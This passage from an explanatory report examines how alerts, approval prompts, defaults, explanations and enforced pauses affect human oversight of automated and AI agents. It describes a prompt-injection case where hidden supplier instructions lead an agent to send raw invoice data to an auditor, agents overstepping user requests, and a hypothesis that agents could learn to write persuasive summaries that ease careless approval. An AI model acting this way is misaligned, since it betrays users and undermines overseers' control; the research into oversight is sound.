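| Two alert levels | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
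| | Yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Three alert levels | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| | Yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

Grading the alerts reduced the number of wrong decisions, mainly because participants repaired fewer containers that had no fault. It did not detectably reduce the number of faults they missed. Participants with three alert levels ignored nearly all the yellow warnings, about six of which indicated real faults.

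These participants had in effect treated yellow as green, so the benefit might have come from a stricter threshold for acting rather than from the extra levels. *Do we really need more stages?* (Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey, 2019) tested this by adding a single-level alarm with a stricter threshold, which was right 69% of the time. Participants acted on all its alarms and missed fewer faults than those with any other system, even though the alarm itself missed more. This result may not apply to the insurer, whose overseers can look at the evidence and whose stricter flags would still be wrong more often than right.

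The insurer could combine its two settings by showing the 169 strongest flags in red and the other 416 in amber. About 41% of the red flags would be right, compared with only 5% of the amber ones. If overseers treated amber cases as clear, the dashboard would work like the stricter detector and leave 30 errors unexamined. The amber label would make this worse if managers took it to mean that someone had reviewed the case.

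Red labels can also reduce checking. In an earlier experiment with two alert levels, cited by Wiczorek and colleagues, participants who couldn't check the data acted on 99% of red alarms and 31% of lesser warnings. Those who could check did so for 92% of the lesser warnings but only 37% of the red alarms. They acted on the remaining red alarms without checking, although about one in eight red alarms was false. Their decisions were no worse overall than those of people with a single alert level, and they got more of their other work done. Skipping checks in this way seems reasonable when a needless repair is cheap, but not when the action is hard to undo.

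Graded warnings don't always help. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), found that adding an alert level to a cockpit traffic display brought no advantage. The levels reflected the distance between aircraft, so the experiment only partly tests warnings graded by likelihood.

### What a ranked queue leaves out

A ranked queue shows overseers where to start and, when time runs out, what to skip. Suppose the insurer ranks its 585 flagged claims by suspicion and the overseer has 14 hours a week to review them. They can review about 169, which contain 70 errors if the ranking matches the detector's stricter setting. In random order, the same number of claims would contain about 26. Ranking helps here, but 20 errors remain further down the list and another ten were never flagged.

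An overseer who always starts at the top may also never reach older claims near the bottom if each week brings new ones that rank higher. Ranking by money has a similar effect on small claims, even when $300 matters a great deal to the claimant. Rank is also relative, so the top claim in a week with hardly any errors has the same position as the top claim in a week with many. The overseer therefore needs some other sign of how strong the evidence is.

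The unflagged claims will probably get even less attention. In Manzey and colleagues' experiments, participants who could check the data checked almost no green lights when those lights were right 98% of the time. They checked about 40% when the lights were right 93% of the time, but only about 9% if they also had a third task. The insurer's unflagged decisions are right 99.9% of the time, so an overseer who checked them at random would take about 78 hours to find each error.

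*Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) gives an operator's failure to react as an example of "apparent over-reliance". The word "apparent" fits many such omissions, because an overseer who spends all their hours on the queue may not particularly trust the detector. The more serious problem is that the detector's misses can share a cause. The insurer's detector can't process photographs, so errors visible only in photographs will keep going unflagged. Working through the queue faster would not reveal that pattern, but checking a small sample of unflagged claims with photographs could.

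Direct evidence about ranked queues is scarce. The closest experiment is in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023). Participants steered a ship on a screen and tried to identify which of six others was hunting or shadowing it. People in earlier studies had got this right about half the time. An imperfect aid highlighted the most likely ship. Participants often followed it and became faster and more accurate, though they fell short of the best possible performance. Adding a reason for the highlight made little difference. The experiment shows that highlighting one case steers people's choices, but it can't show whether they would overlook a second hostile ship, because each trial contained only one.

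Skilled operators are selective even without a ranking. In *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton reports Duncan's 1972 finding that when seven alarms came on together, the skilled operator never seemed to use more than four and often used only one. The operator followed the most likely explanations and checked selected readings. A software ranking could replace that selection with a worse one, or make the selection for a less experienced person.

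### Stop buttons beside weak signals

A display can also lead people to intervene when nothing is wrong. Suppose the insurer's dashboard shows the day's flag count beside a large button marked "Quarantine system". The average is 117 flags per working day. If flags arise independently, chance alone will produce 135 or more on about one working day in 20. If the counter turns red at 135, the overseer will see a red number beside the button roughly once a month even if nothing is wrong. Pressing the button would hold up about 2,000 claims, of which the AI system would have decided about 1,980 correctly.

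Experiments suggest that some overseers would press it. In the joystick experiment, participants followed 35% of false alarms although they could read the gauge themselves. In Manzey and colleagues' experiment without checks, participants who responded to some alarms and ignored others acted on an average of 20% of alarms when only 10% were right, and on 66% when half were right. People also seem to fear misses more than needless actions. When they could check, participants often accepted a 10% risk of a needless repair but rarely a 10% risk of missing a fault, although both mistakes carried the same penalty.

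None of these experiments varied the control itself. To show that a prominent button causes needless stops, a researcher would have to present the same weak signal with the button either beside it or in a menu, and include many days on which the system was working properly. Until someone does so, the effect is a reasonable inference from how people respond to alarms. Hiding the button would also make an overseer lose time looking for it during a real failure. The insurer could avoid much of the problem by putting a smaller action next to the weak signal, such as holding one suspicious payment for an hour, and requiring stronger evidence before the dashboard suggests stopping the whole system.

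## Approve buttons, defaults and repeated requests

A stop button interrupts a running system, whereas an approval request requires a person to permit or refuse one proposed action before it happens. The insurer's "Reverse and pay" button is an example of an approval request. AI agents produce far more of these requests, sometimes hundreds in a session.

An approval request includes a button, a description of the action and some evidence. The description may be poor, and refusing may take more effort than agreeing. The request also has a default outcome if nobody answers, and the overseer may already have handled forty similar requests that morning. Designers can change each of these features separately.

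### The action and the evidence beside it

Coding agents often ask permission to run a command, and many show only the command. Approving `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever code that file contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about AI agents and people's files. Uninformative prompts like this were a factor in 31 of the reports. Automatic approval was a factor in 80, and some of those users had turned it on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts.

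A prompt can also describe an action accurately without revealing why it is harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved that recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so only someone who knows how the agent made the file can see the problem.

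Hossain and colleagues tested four versions of the prompt on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 per version. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them bad.

| What the prompt showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
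| The same facts, organised around a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

According to the consequence statement in the invoice case, the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The volunteer still had to judge whether that broke the user's instructions.

Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. The advantage of the consequence statement over the log is less certain. It was 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, with a plausible range from 3.8 points worse to 19.7 points better.

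The volunteers' answers also give rough values for the two measures from signal detection theory, with bad requests as the signal and refusals as the response. Sensitivity rises from about 1.26 with the least detailed prompt to about 1.77 with the most detailed, while the evidence threshold for refusing falls from about 0.75 to 0.19. People with more evidence were better at telling bad requests from good ones, but they also refused more readily. A designer who looked only at responses to bad requests would therefore overestimate how much the display improved people's ability to tell the two apart.

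The extra refusals matter because bad requests are usually much rarer than one in two. Suppose 30 requests in 1,000 are bad and reviewers perform as the volunteers did. With the barest prompt, they would approve about 16 bad requests and refuse about 81 good ones. With the consequence statement, they would approve about seven bad requests and refuse about 137 good ones, and reviewing would take roughly nine hours instead of four and a half. The extra time and refusals are worthwhile for bank transfers but not for edits that anyone can undo. Actual rates would probably differ somewhat, since people who rarely see a bad request may become less ready to refuse.

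### Refusing once and agreeing for good

Someone using an agent wants the job finished, and refusing a request delays it. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster.

Refusals are also harder to express. Someone who refuses to let an agent delete a file may want to keep that file, or may think that deleting files is the wrong way to solve the problem. A plain "no" doesn't distinguish the two, so the agent may try the same approach on another file, and the user would have to refuse again. Salerno and colleagues recommend separate answers for rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach.

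Users often approve actions permanently. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, used to ask by default before running commands or changing files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 62% of users had either switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. About half of active command-line users had written their own rules allowing such commands, and nearly all of those users had rules broad enough to permit almost anything.

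A more careful approach is to have people set rules in advance, when no half-finished job is waiting. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

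Participants who reviewed each action separately blocked about 60% of this overreach, while those who set rules in advance blocked about 40%. The second group could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions when the agent was about to act. When the agent then asked about overreach, they approved 67% of the requests, compared with 40% among participants who reviewed each action.

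In the rules group, 60% of overreach went through even with every "never" counted as a refusal. The strictest participants choosing "never", which left only the lenient ones to be asked, therefore can't fully explain the result. People who had written a rule may have felt that they had dealt with the risk. The comparison has two weaknesses. Yan assigned some later recruits only to the rules group, so assignment was not fully random. Some of the overreach may also have been welcome, since 88% of the participants who reviewed actions one at a time let the agent phone the airport to confirm the flight.

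### When nobody answers

Every request needs a default for when the overseer is away or too slow, either waiting for approval or going ahead unless vetoed. Let *p* be the share of proposed actions that are bad, *B* the harm from carrying out a bad one and *D* the loss from holding up a good one. For unanswered requests, going ahead is better on average when

(1 − *p*) × *D* > *p* × *B*.

If 30 of every 1,000 requests are bad, going ahead by default is better than waiting unless a bad action does more than about 32 times as much harm as a delay. Deleting a customer database is well above that threshold, while renaming a draft is below it, so a single default for all of an agent's actions will be wrong for many of them.

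In missile defence, both *B* and *D* are very large, since holding fire can be as deadly as firing at the wrong target. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's AEGIS, two systems that detect, track and shoot down aircraft and missiles. Both offer a choice of default.

| If nobody acts | Patriot | AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| The system identifies a threat but does not fire | Semiautomatic engagement mode | Auto SM doctrine |
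| The system fires | Automatic engagement mode | Auto-Special doctrine |

The Army and Navy used these similar options differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, partly because a ballistic missile leaves operators little time. The Navy preferred human decisions. Several sailors helped identify each aircraft, and a 1991 training manual warned them that the equipment for telling friend from foe might be malfunctioning.

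During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot air defense system was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them it misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some of the incidents the system was in semiautomatic mode, and a person confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified target. Kahn and colleagues trace this to the Army's guidance, to training that consisted largely of rote drills, and to Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War. Operators had learned to engage early and trust the system, and having to confirm an attack did not counteract that training.

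In the best-known AEGIS disaster, the crew had the authority and the right information but misread it under extreme stress. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, while fighting Iranian vessels, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. AEGIS had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending.

A handful of incidents 15 years apart can't show which default is safer. The Patriot cases show that requiring confirmation doesn't guarantee a second judgement. The Vincennes case suggests that a crew trained to distrust its equipment won't necessarily make better decisions. Besides choosing the mode, both services decided how to train the operator and how many people would look at the evidence.

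Designers of agents can set different defaults for different actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting in which most actions go ahead without a prompt and an automated check blocks those that look dangerous. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the program asks the user, or stops if there is no user to ask. This seems sensible, because repeated blocks suggest that something is wrong with the whole task, and an unattended agent shouldn't keep trying.

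### Requests that keep coming

Anthropic uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Like alert fatigue, it comes from repetition, but it is worse in one respect, because a user who clicks "yes" without considering the request allows an action they didn't choose, while a doctor who ignores an alert continues with the treatment they had chosen.

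In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 107 practitioners answered questions about permissions. Of these, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. About three-quarters said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, so at least some of the inattention is selective.

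Developers who carefully review an agent's code do not reliably take the same care when approving its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers, 64% of whom often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. A deleted folder or a leaked password may leave no trace in the finished code, so reviewing the code later won't make up for a careless approval.

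Wu and colleagues found that developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review. Seventy per cent of them often did so for some type of action, compared with 43% of those who knew of no such problem. Heavy users may both hear of more problems and click through more prompts, but most of the gap remained after adjusting for how much and how long people had used agents. Developers who inspected line-by-line changes to the code reported reviewing several risky kinds of action more closely. Having something concrete to look at may help, or careful people may be more likely to do both.

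These are people's own accounts of their habits, whereas Anthropic's August 2026 figures come partly from behaviour. Users of Claude Code approved 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% reported in the company's earlier post. To test how reliable such approvals were, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

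Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. About 17% of testers refused early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

With so many testers, chance would shift the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way, but the figure may not hold for developers in their everyday work. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a dangerous command threatened nothing they cared about, and some may have assumed that a test environment was safe. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not on what. A developer whose own files are at stake might read more carefully, or might be in more of a hurry.

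Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the result would look the same whether one tester in seven read every prompt or every tester read one prompt in seven. An employer could look for better reviewers in the first case, but would do better to reduce the number of prompts in the second.

The fall from 17% to 5% fits approval fatigue, but Anthropic does not report whether the vendor randomized the command's position. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who always clicked fastest. Anthropic also doesn't report how often testers refused safe commands, so readers can't calculate *d'* or *c*. Tired testers may have stopped reading, or they may have read the command and approved it anyway.

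Anthropic published these results in an announcement where it argued for making its automated check the default. That doesn't make the count of 143 wrong, but it is a good reason to want an independent replication.

People did much better in the other two experiments. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused 45% of bad requests even with the barest prompt, and Yan's participants blocked about 60% of overreach when each action needed their approval. But judging requests was their whole task, they saw at most 18 requests, and more than a third of those were bad. The 13.6% is better evidence about people who are busy with something else and have seen a long run of harmless prompts, but it doesn't show the limit of what human reviewers can do.

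### What an approval rate leaves open

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click through without reading. That may well be true, but an approval rate is as ambiguous as the override rates for alerts. Suppose 30 of 1,000 requests are bad. Each of the three reviewers below approves 97% of the 1,000.

| Reviewer | Bad requests refused (of 30) | Good requests refused (of 970) |
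|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 30 | 0 |
| Catches bad requests at the testers' rate | 4 | 26 |
| Refuses 30 requests at random | 1 | 29 |

Reviewers can't catch more bad requests than they refuse. Someone who approved 97% of the 1,000 requests refused 30. If 100 requests were bad, at least 70 of them got through. If only one was bad, at least 29 of the refusals had no safety reason. A manager who doesn't know how many requests were bad can't tell a skilled reviewer from a random one, so some auditors plant requests whose correct answer they already know.

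Users also refuse requests for reasons unrelated to danger. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they stepped in while an agent was working, 65% said it had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Some of the 3% of prompts that Claude Code users refused were probably for harmless commands that were part of an approach the users didn't like.

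### Why plans may draw more scrutiny

Before starting a larger job, Claude Code can present a plan for approval. Users rejected 39% of these plans, 13 times the rate for single prompts. This difference alone does not establish that people review plans properly or that designers should ask for approval of plans instead of steps.

Plans do have some advantages for a reviewer. They are less frequent, and they arrive before the agent has done any work, when changing course is easy. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that plans and previews of changes carry the most information of any approval prompt, while command prompts, the most common kind in practice, often consist of a single raw line. A developer can object to a plan without decoding anything, and most of the reasons developers give for stepping in concern the agent's direction, which a plan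 shows.

But the 39% could also arise without extra scrutiny. Plans may be worse than commands, since there are many ways to misunderstand a job and most commands are routine. A user may reject a plan to add a step, which is closer to editing than to refusing. People who ask for plans may also be more careful than average or have harder jobs. Anthropic's data can't separate these explanations. The rate also differs between tools. Engineers using HULA, another coding tool, approved 82% of the plans they received, according to *Waypoint* (2026).

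To isolate the effect, an experiment would need to show some people a mistake in a plan and others the same mistake in a single prompt, with equal numbers of requests and equal shares of bad ones. Without such an experiment, the comparison of 39% with 3% mainly shows that the same users push back in some circumstances, so they haven't stopped reading altogether.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of a later action. Suppose an agent at the insurer proposes to find every refused leak claim, look for invoices that describe a sudden failure, and pay those claims. An overseer might reasonably approve. The agent would then pay $4,200 for the floorboards with months of rot, and nothing in the plan would have shown the mistake.

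People who have approved a plan may then look less closely at the work. *Waypoint* describes research in which participants sometimes assumed that an agent had followed its plan, and used the plan to save effort in reviewing the code. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found a similar pattern in three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 people. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by saying that the agent's process was reasonable. People also found fewer errors with a flowchart of the agent's process than with either of two other summaries of its work. The samples are tiny, but people plausibly find a result more credible when the method is sensible, even if the agent carried out one of the steps badly.

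Reviewing a plan lets the overseer catch a wrong goal or a bad approach early. To catch a wrong file or recipient, the overseer still needs a prompt just before the individual action that shows the actual file and recipient.

### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that approval fatigue is more lasting than tiredness that passes after a break, and sum this up as "oversight degrades the overseer". In their account, an agent's actions arrive faster than users can review them, so users approve quickly and rely on shortcuts. The agent also does the work that would have kept up their skills, so after some months they are less able to recognise a bad action even when they do look.

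In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called the ironies of automation. The more an automated system can do, the less its operator practises and the less they know about its current state. Yet the operator has to step in when the system can't cope, which tends to be when the job is hardest. A claims overseer who has only clicked "approve" for two years would be out of practice when they had to judge the most unusual claims.

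Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on people's reactions, and may count an approval as a sign that the agent did well. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour agents that write confident, easily skimmed summaries, which would make careless approval even easier. In the table of reviewers, the one who catches bad requests at the testers' rate approves 970 requests, 26 of which are bad. This reviewer's approval lowers the chance that a request is bad from 3% to about 2.7%, so a developer who trained on it would learn almost nothing about safety.

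The evidence for these claims is uneven. The surveys and Anthropic's experiment support the claim about short-term fatigue, with the reservations already given. Mitchell and colleagues base their claim about lasting loss of skill on developers' own reports and on research into automation and AI use in general, including early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. A more direct test would follow the same overseers for a year, then measure how many bad actions they catch after a rest. The feedback loop is a plausible hypothesis about training, and the size of any effect would depend on how much weight developers give to approvals.

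Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions. They also argue that agents are improving too fast for people to adjust their habits.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026), however, provides some evidence that users adapt. New users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The numbers are consistent with that interpretation, and watching could be a better use of attention than clicking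 through prompts. But a user who approves each step has less need to interrupt, so the two interruption rates aren't directly comparable. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and the figures don't measure how many harmful actions these users noticed in time.

The second objection is that better displays will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, and recommend, for example, letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing all the changes together. But they argue that no display will make up for an exhausting shift or a reviewer's lack of expertise. They also recommend that employers rotate reviewers, have them regularly do the underlying work without AI, and avoid asking anyone to approve work they benefit from. This reply is convincing, and the Patriot incidents support it, since there was a confirmation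 step but training had made it ineffective. The last recommendation is hard to apply to an ordinary user of an agent, who is both the reviewer and the beneficiary.

The third objection is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has shown AI to be that reliable, that safety rules require oversight now, and that training a system on the preferences of worn-out reviewers would pass their failings on to it. This is a strong argument against abandoning oversight today, but a weaker one against the more modest proposal to hand routine approvals to a machine, because a machine doesn't tire after 50 prompts.

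Anthropic proposes roughly that division of labour, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Overseers would see far fewer requests, and a larger share of them would deserve a refusal, which should reduce fatigue. But overseers would also see fewer ordinary actions, so they might find it harder to recognise an unusual one. This is another instance of Bainbridge's irony, and a reason to give overseers regular practice on routine cases even if a machine could handle them all.

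## Explanations, confidence figures and enforced pauses

Overseers who received fewer approval requests would have more time for each one, but they would still need a way to tell good advice from bad. Designers have tried giving reasons for the recommendation, showing a figure for the machine's confidence, and withholding the recommendation until the person has thought about the case. Another approach is to show the evidence for each possible answer without recommending one.

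### Showing the reasons for a recommendation

An explanation can help people catch an error only if the error shows up in it. Researchers at the University of Western Australia have run several experiments with a task that meets this condition. Participants chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on a mission. They compared travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect each vehicle, weighted each factor by its stated importance, and adjusted for conditions along the route, such as rain or traffic. A computer made the same calculations but sometimes overlooked a condition or got its effect wrong. The most detailed display showed a bar for each score, a symbol for each condition the computer had counted, and the amount it had added or subtracted. Participants could therefore spot an overlooked rainstorm by its missing symbol.

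In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students each completed 200 of these missions. Each mission came with a recommendation, and the recommendations were right 75% of the time. Each student used a display with little explanation for half the missions and one with a detailed explanation for the other half.

| | Little explanation | Detailed explanation |
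|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Sensitivity to whether advice was correct (*d'*) | 1.81 | 2.15 |
| Average time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |

Better sensitivity should help people both accept correct advice and reject wrong advice, but the students also agreed more readily when they had the detailed explanation. With correct advice as the signal, their threshold for agreeing fell from −0.25 to −0.39. If the threshold had stayed at −0.25, the gain in sensitivity would have raised the share of wrong advice they rejected by about five percentage points.

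This readiness to agree wasn't necessarily a mistake, though Tatasciore and colleagues warn designers about it. When advice is right 75% of the time and following wrong advice is as bad as rejecting good advice, the best threshold for someone with a sensitivity of 2.15 is about −0.51. By that standard, the students were still slightly too reluctant to agree. Their readiness would be a problem in work where following wrong advice does much more harm.

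*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier experiment in which 193 people used an aid that worked without error on either 65% or 90% of missions. With moderately detailed explanations, people made less use of correct advice from the less reliable aid. With fully detailed explanations, the aid's reliability made no detectable difference. The extra detail therefore helped people recognise good advice from the less reliable aid. It did not help them reject bad advice from the more reliable one, which they rejected 65% of the time with full detail and 67% with moderate detail. People may not have studied the reasoning of an aid they had come to trust, or they may have looked at it without noticing the error. The experiment couldn't distinguish between these possibilities.

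These experiments always combined the explanation with a recommendation. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) separated them. Each of 142 students completed 60 missions with a recommendation, which was right 82.5% of the time, and 60 without one. Some students saw no added information, while others saw a moderate or full account of the computer's calculations.

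Students chose the right vehicle in 89% of missions with a recommendation and 85% without. Added information improved accuracy to 91% when there was a recommendation, but made no detectable difference when there was none. The difference between these two effects was not significant (*p* = 0.28), so the experiment doesn't establish that explanations work only alongside a recommendation.

The recommendation slightly reduced students' ability to tell whether the computer's information was accurate, from 94% to 93%. This is consistent with the idea that people read less carefully when they are given an answer, but the loss was small compared with the four-point gain in the accuracy of their decisions. The recommendations improved decisions overall even though more than one in six was wrong. Wrong advice in the icing experiment did not improve decisions, but the researchers examined it separately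 from correct advice. The students could also check every sum and learned the right answer after each mission, and few overseers can do either.

In the 2025 experiment, students with added information took longer per correct decision than those without it (17.8 seconds compared with 14.2). But students with the full account were faster than those with the moderate one (15.7 seconds compared with 19.9), probably because they didn't have to reconstruct the calculations themselves.

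Most of this evidence comes from students doing arithmetic, although Tatasciore and colleagues cite studies with trained users, including nuclear operators, that generally found better performance with more explanation. A harder problem for the insurer is that the explanation may not reveal its detector's error. "The invoice describes a sudden failure, but the refusal cites a slow leak" accurately explains why the detector flagged the plumbing claim. But the detector never processed the photograph of the rotten floorboards, so explaining its reasoning more fully would only make the flag more convincing. A line reading "Photographs not examined" would help more by showing the overseer where to look, much as the missing symbol did in the vehicle task.

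### Confidence figures

Designers add confidence figures so that people will check the advice most likely to be wrong. About half the students in the 2024 experiment saw each recommendation labelled "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They learned beforehand that these labels meant 90% and 60% confidence, and the labels were accurate.

The students used the confidence labels. They rejected 74% of wrong advice when the label showed moderate confidence, but only 64% when it showed high confidence. They also accepted slightly less of the correct advice when the confidence shown was lower, 87% compared with 91%. Overall, they did no better than students who saw no labels, and the labels did not make the detailed explanation more useful.

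Even accurate confidence labels may have been able to improve the students' decisions only slightly. A student with a sensitivity of 2 who always used the best threshold would decide about 87.3% of missions correctly without labels, and about 88.8% with the best separate threshold for each label. The gain would be only 1.5 percentage points because advice at both confidence levels was right more often than not and the student could already judge most cases.

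Confidence figures are more useful when low confidence means that the advice is usually wrong. Tatasciore and colleagues discuss a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, again with pilots in icing conditions, in which low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time. Pilots who saw the aid's current confidence followed wrong advice less often than those who knew only its overall reliability. Pilots commonly rejected all low-confidence advice, including the quarter that was right. This was a sensible rule if they had no better evidence.

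People may also depend on such figures more when they are busy. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest this is one reason graded alarms helped in some earlier experiments, where participants had a second task. But Bartlett and McCarley found no benefit from more finely graded advice in their dot task, whether given as a percentage or a likelihood ratio.

The main danger is a confident error. If the insurer's detector calculates its confidence from only the claim form and the invoice, it could show 95% for the plumbing claim while the evidence against it is in an attachment. A reviewer who saw that figure would be less likely to open the attachment. Before displaying confidence figures, the insurer should compare them with actual results, including separately for claims with photographs, because the detector might be well calibrated on average but badly overconfident about those claims.

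### Warnings about errors and less condensed ratings

A simpler remedy is to tell people that the system makes mistakes. *Check the box!* (Kupfer and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 93 people, mostly psychology students, who used a dashboard to choose five of ten job applicants for each of two positions. The dashboard rated each applicant, but for each position it overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it did not recognise their academic title. Participants could find these errors only by opening an applicant's profile.

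One group read that such systems can make errors and that participants should check all the relevant information. Another read that data protection law made them responsible for the decision, and that they would have to explain it afterwards. A control group received only basic instructions. Within each group, some participants saw a single matching score for each applicant, and others saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality.

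The warning led to more checking. For the first position, warned participants visited an average of 15.2 detailed pages, compared with 8.3 in the control group. But the quality of their choices did not differ significantly from the control group's. Warned participants chose an average of 4.39 of the five best applicants for each position, while the control group chose 4.10 for the first and 4.46 for the second. Stressing responsibility affected neither checking nor choices, and the separate ratings led to no better choices than the single score.

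The warned participants still rated their own decisions higher, at 4.26 out of 5 compared with 3.72. An insurer that relied on its overseers' opinion of the warning would probably conclude it had worked.

Across all participants, those who opened more pages tended to choose better applicants, with correlations of up to 0.49. Making people open more pages might not improve their choices, though, because more careful people may both open more pages and read them better. Some of the warned group's extra checking was also unhelpful. For the second position, they spent significantly longer only on transcripts of applicants' conversations with a chatbot, but the planted errors were visible in the profiles.

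The experiment could have missed a modest benefit, because every group already averaged more than four correct choices out of five. Even so, its results don't support the paper's advice to avoid highly condensed ratings. A single score may still be a bad idea for other reasons, such as an applicant being unable to find out what lowered it.

### Making people think before they see the advice

Since extra checking may not improve decisions, some designers have tried to change when people think about a case. Doctors had already used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt hasty judgements. Methods like these, which require some deliberate thought at the moment of decision, are called cognitive forcing. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) adapted the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*.

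Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals, identified the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI gave correct advice for 75% of the meals. For the rest, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and recommended replacing something else. In the ordinary versions, participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately, and one of these versions also showed the system's confidence when it was low. The forcing versions made them answer before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it.

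| Participants who found the right ingredient | No AI | Immediate advice | Forcing versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Meals where the AI was right (calculated from the other rows) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

When the AI's immediate advice was wrong, only 8% of participants found the right ingredient, even though the advice came with an explanation. Among people who judged the same meals unaided, 49% found it. Forcing reduced the share of participants who chose the AI's wrong ingredient from 64% to 48%.

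However, forcing did not improve overall accuracy, apparently because people also used correct advice slightly less. On these figures, forcing raises accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by about five when the AI is right, so the two effects would cancel out if the AI were wrong about 21% of the time. This estimate is rough because the five-point loss comes from averages that the researchers adjusted and rounded, and because people might respond differently to a more reliable system. But forcing is unlikely to improve overall accuracy much when the advice is nearly always right.

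The three forcing versions did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment offers little reason to prefer a pause to an initial answer. The time a pause adds is easier to estimate. Thirty seconds on each of the insurer's 585 flagged claims adds nearly five hours a week, unless overseers use the pause to read the file, though they might equally spend it on something unrelated.

When the advice was wrong, participants also did best with the versions they liked and trusted least, so forcing could be hard to keep in place. Buçinca and colleagues suggest reserving it for the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. This is sensible, but it requires predicting which cases those are.

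They also report that forcing mainly benefited people who enjoy effortful thinking, though the evidence is mixed. When the AI was wrong, only those people became significantly better at choosing both the right ingredient and the best replacement. But both groups became much better at finding the ingredient, improving from 8% to 29% in the first group and from 9% to 26% among the rest.

### Doctors who judged first

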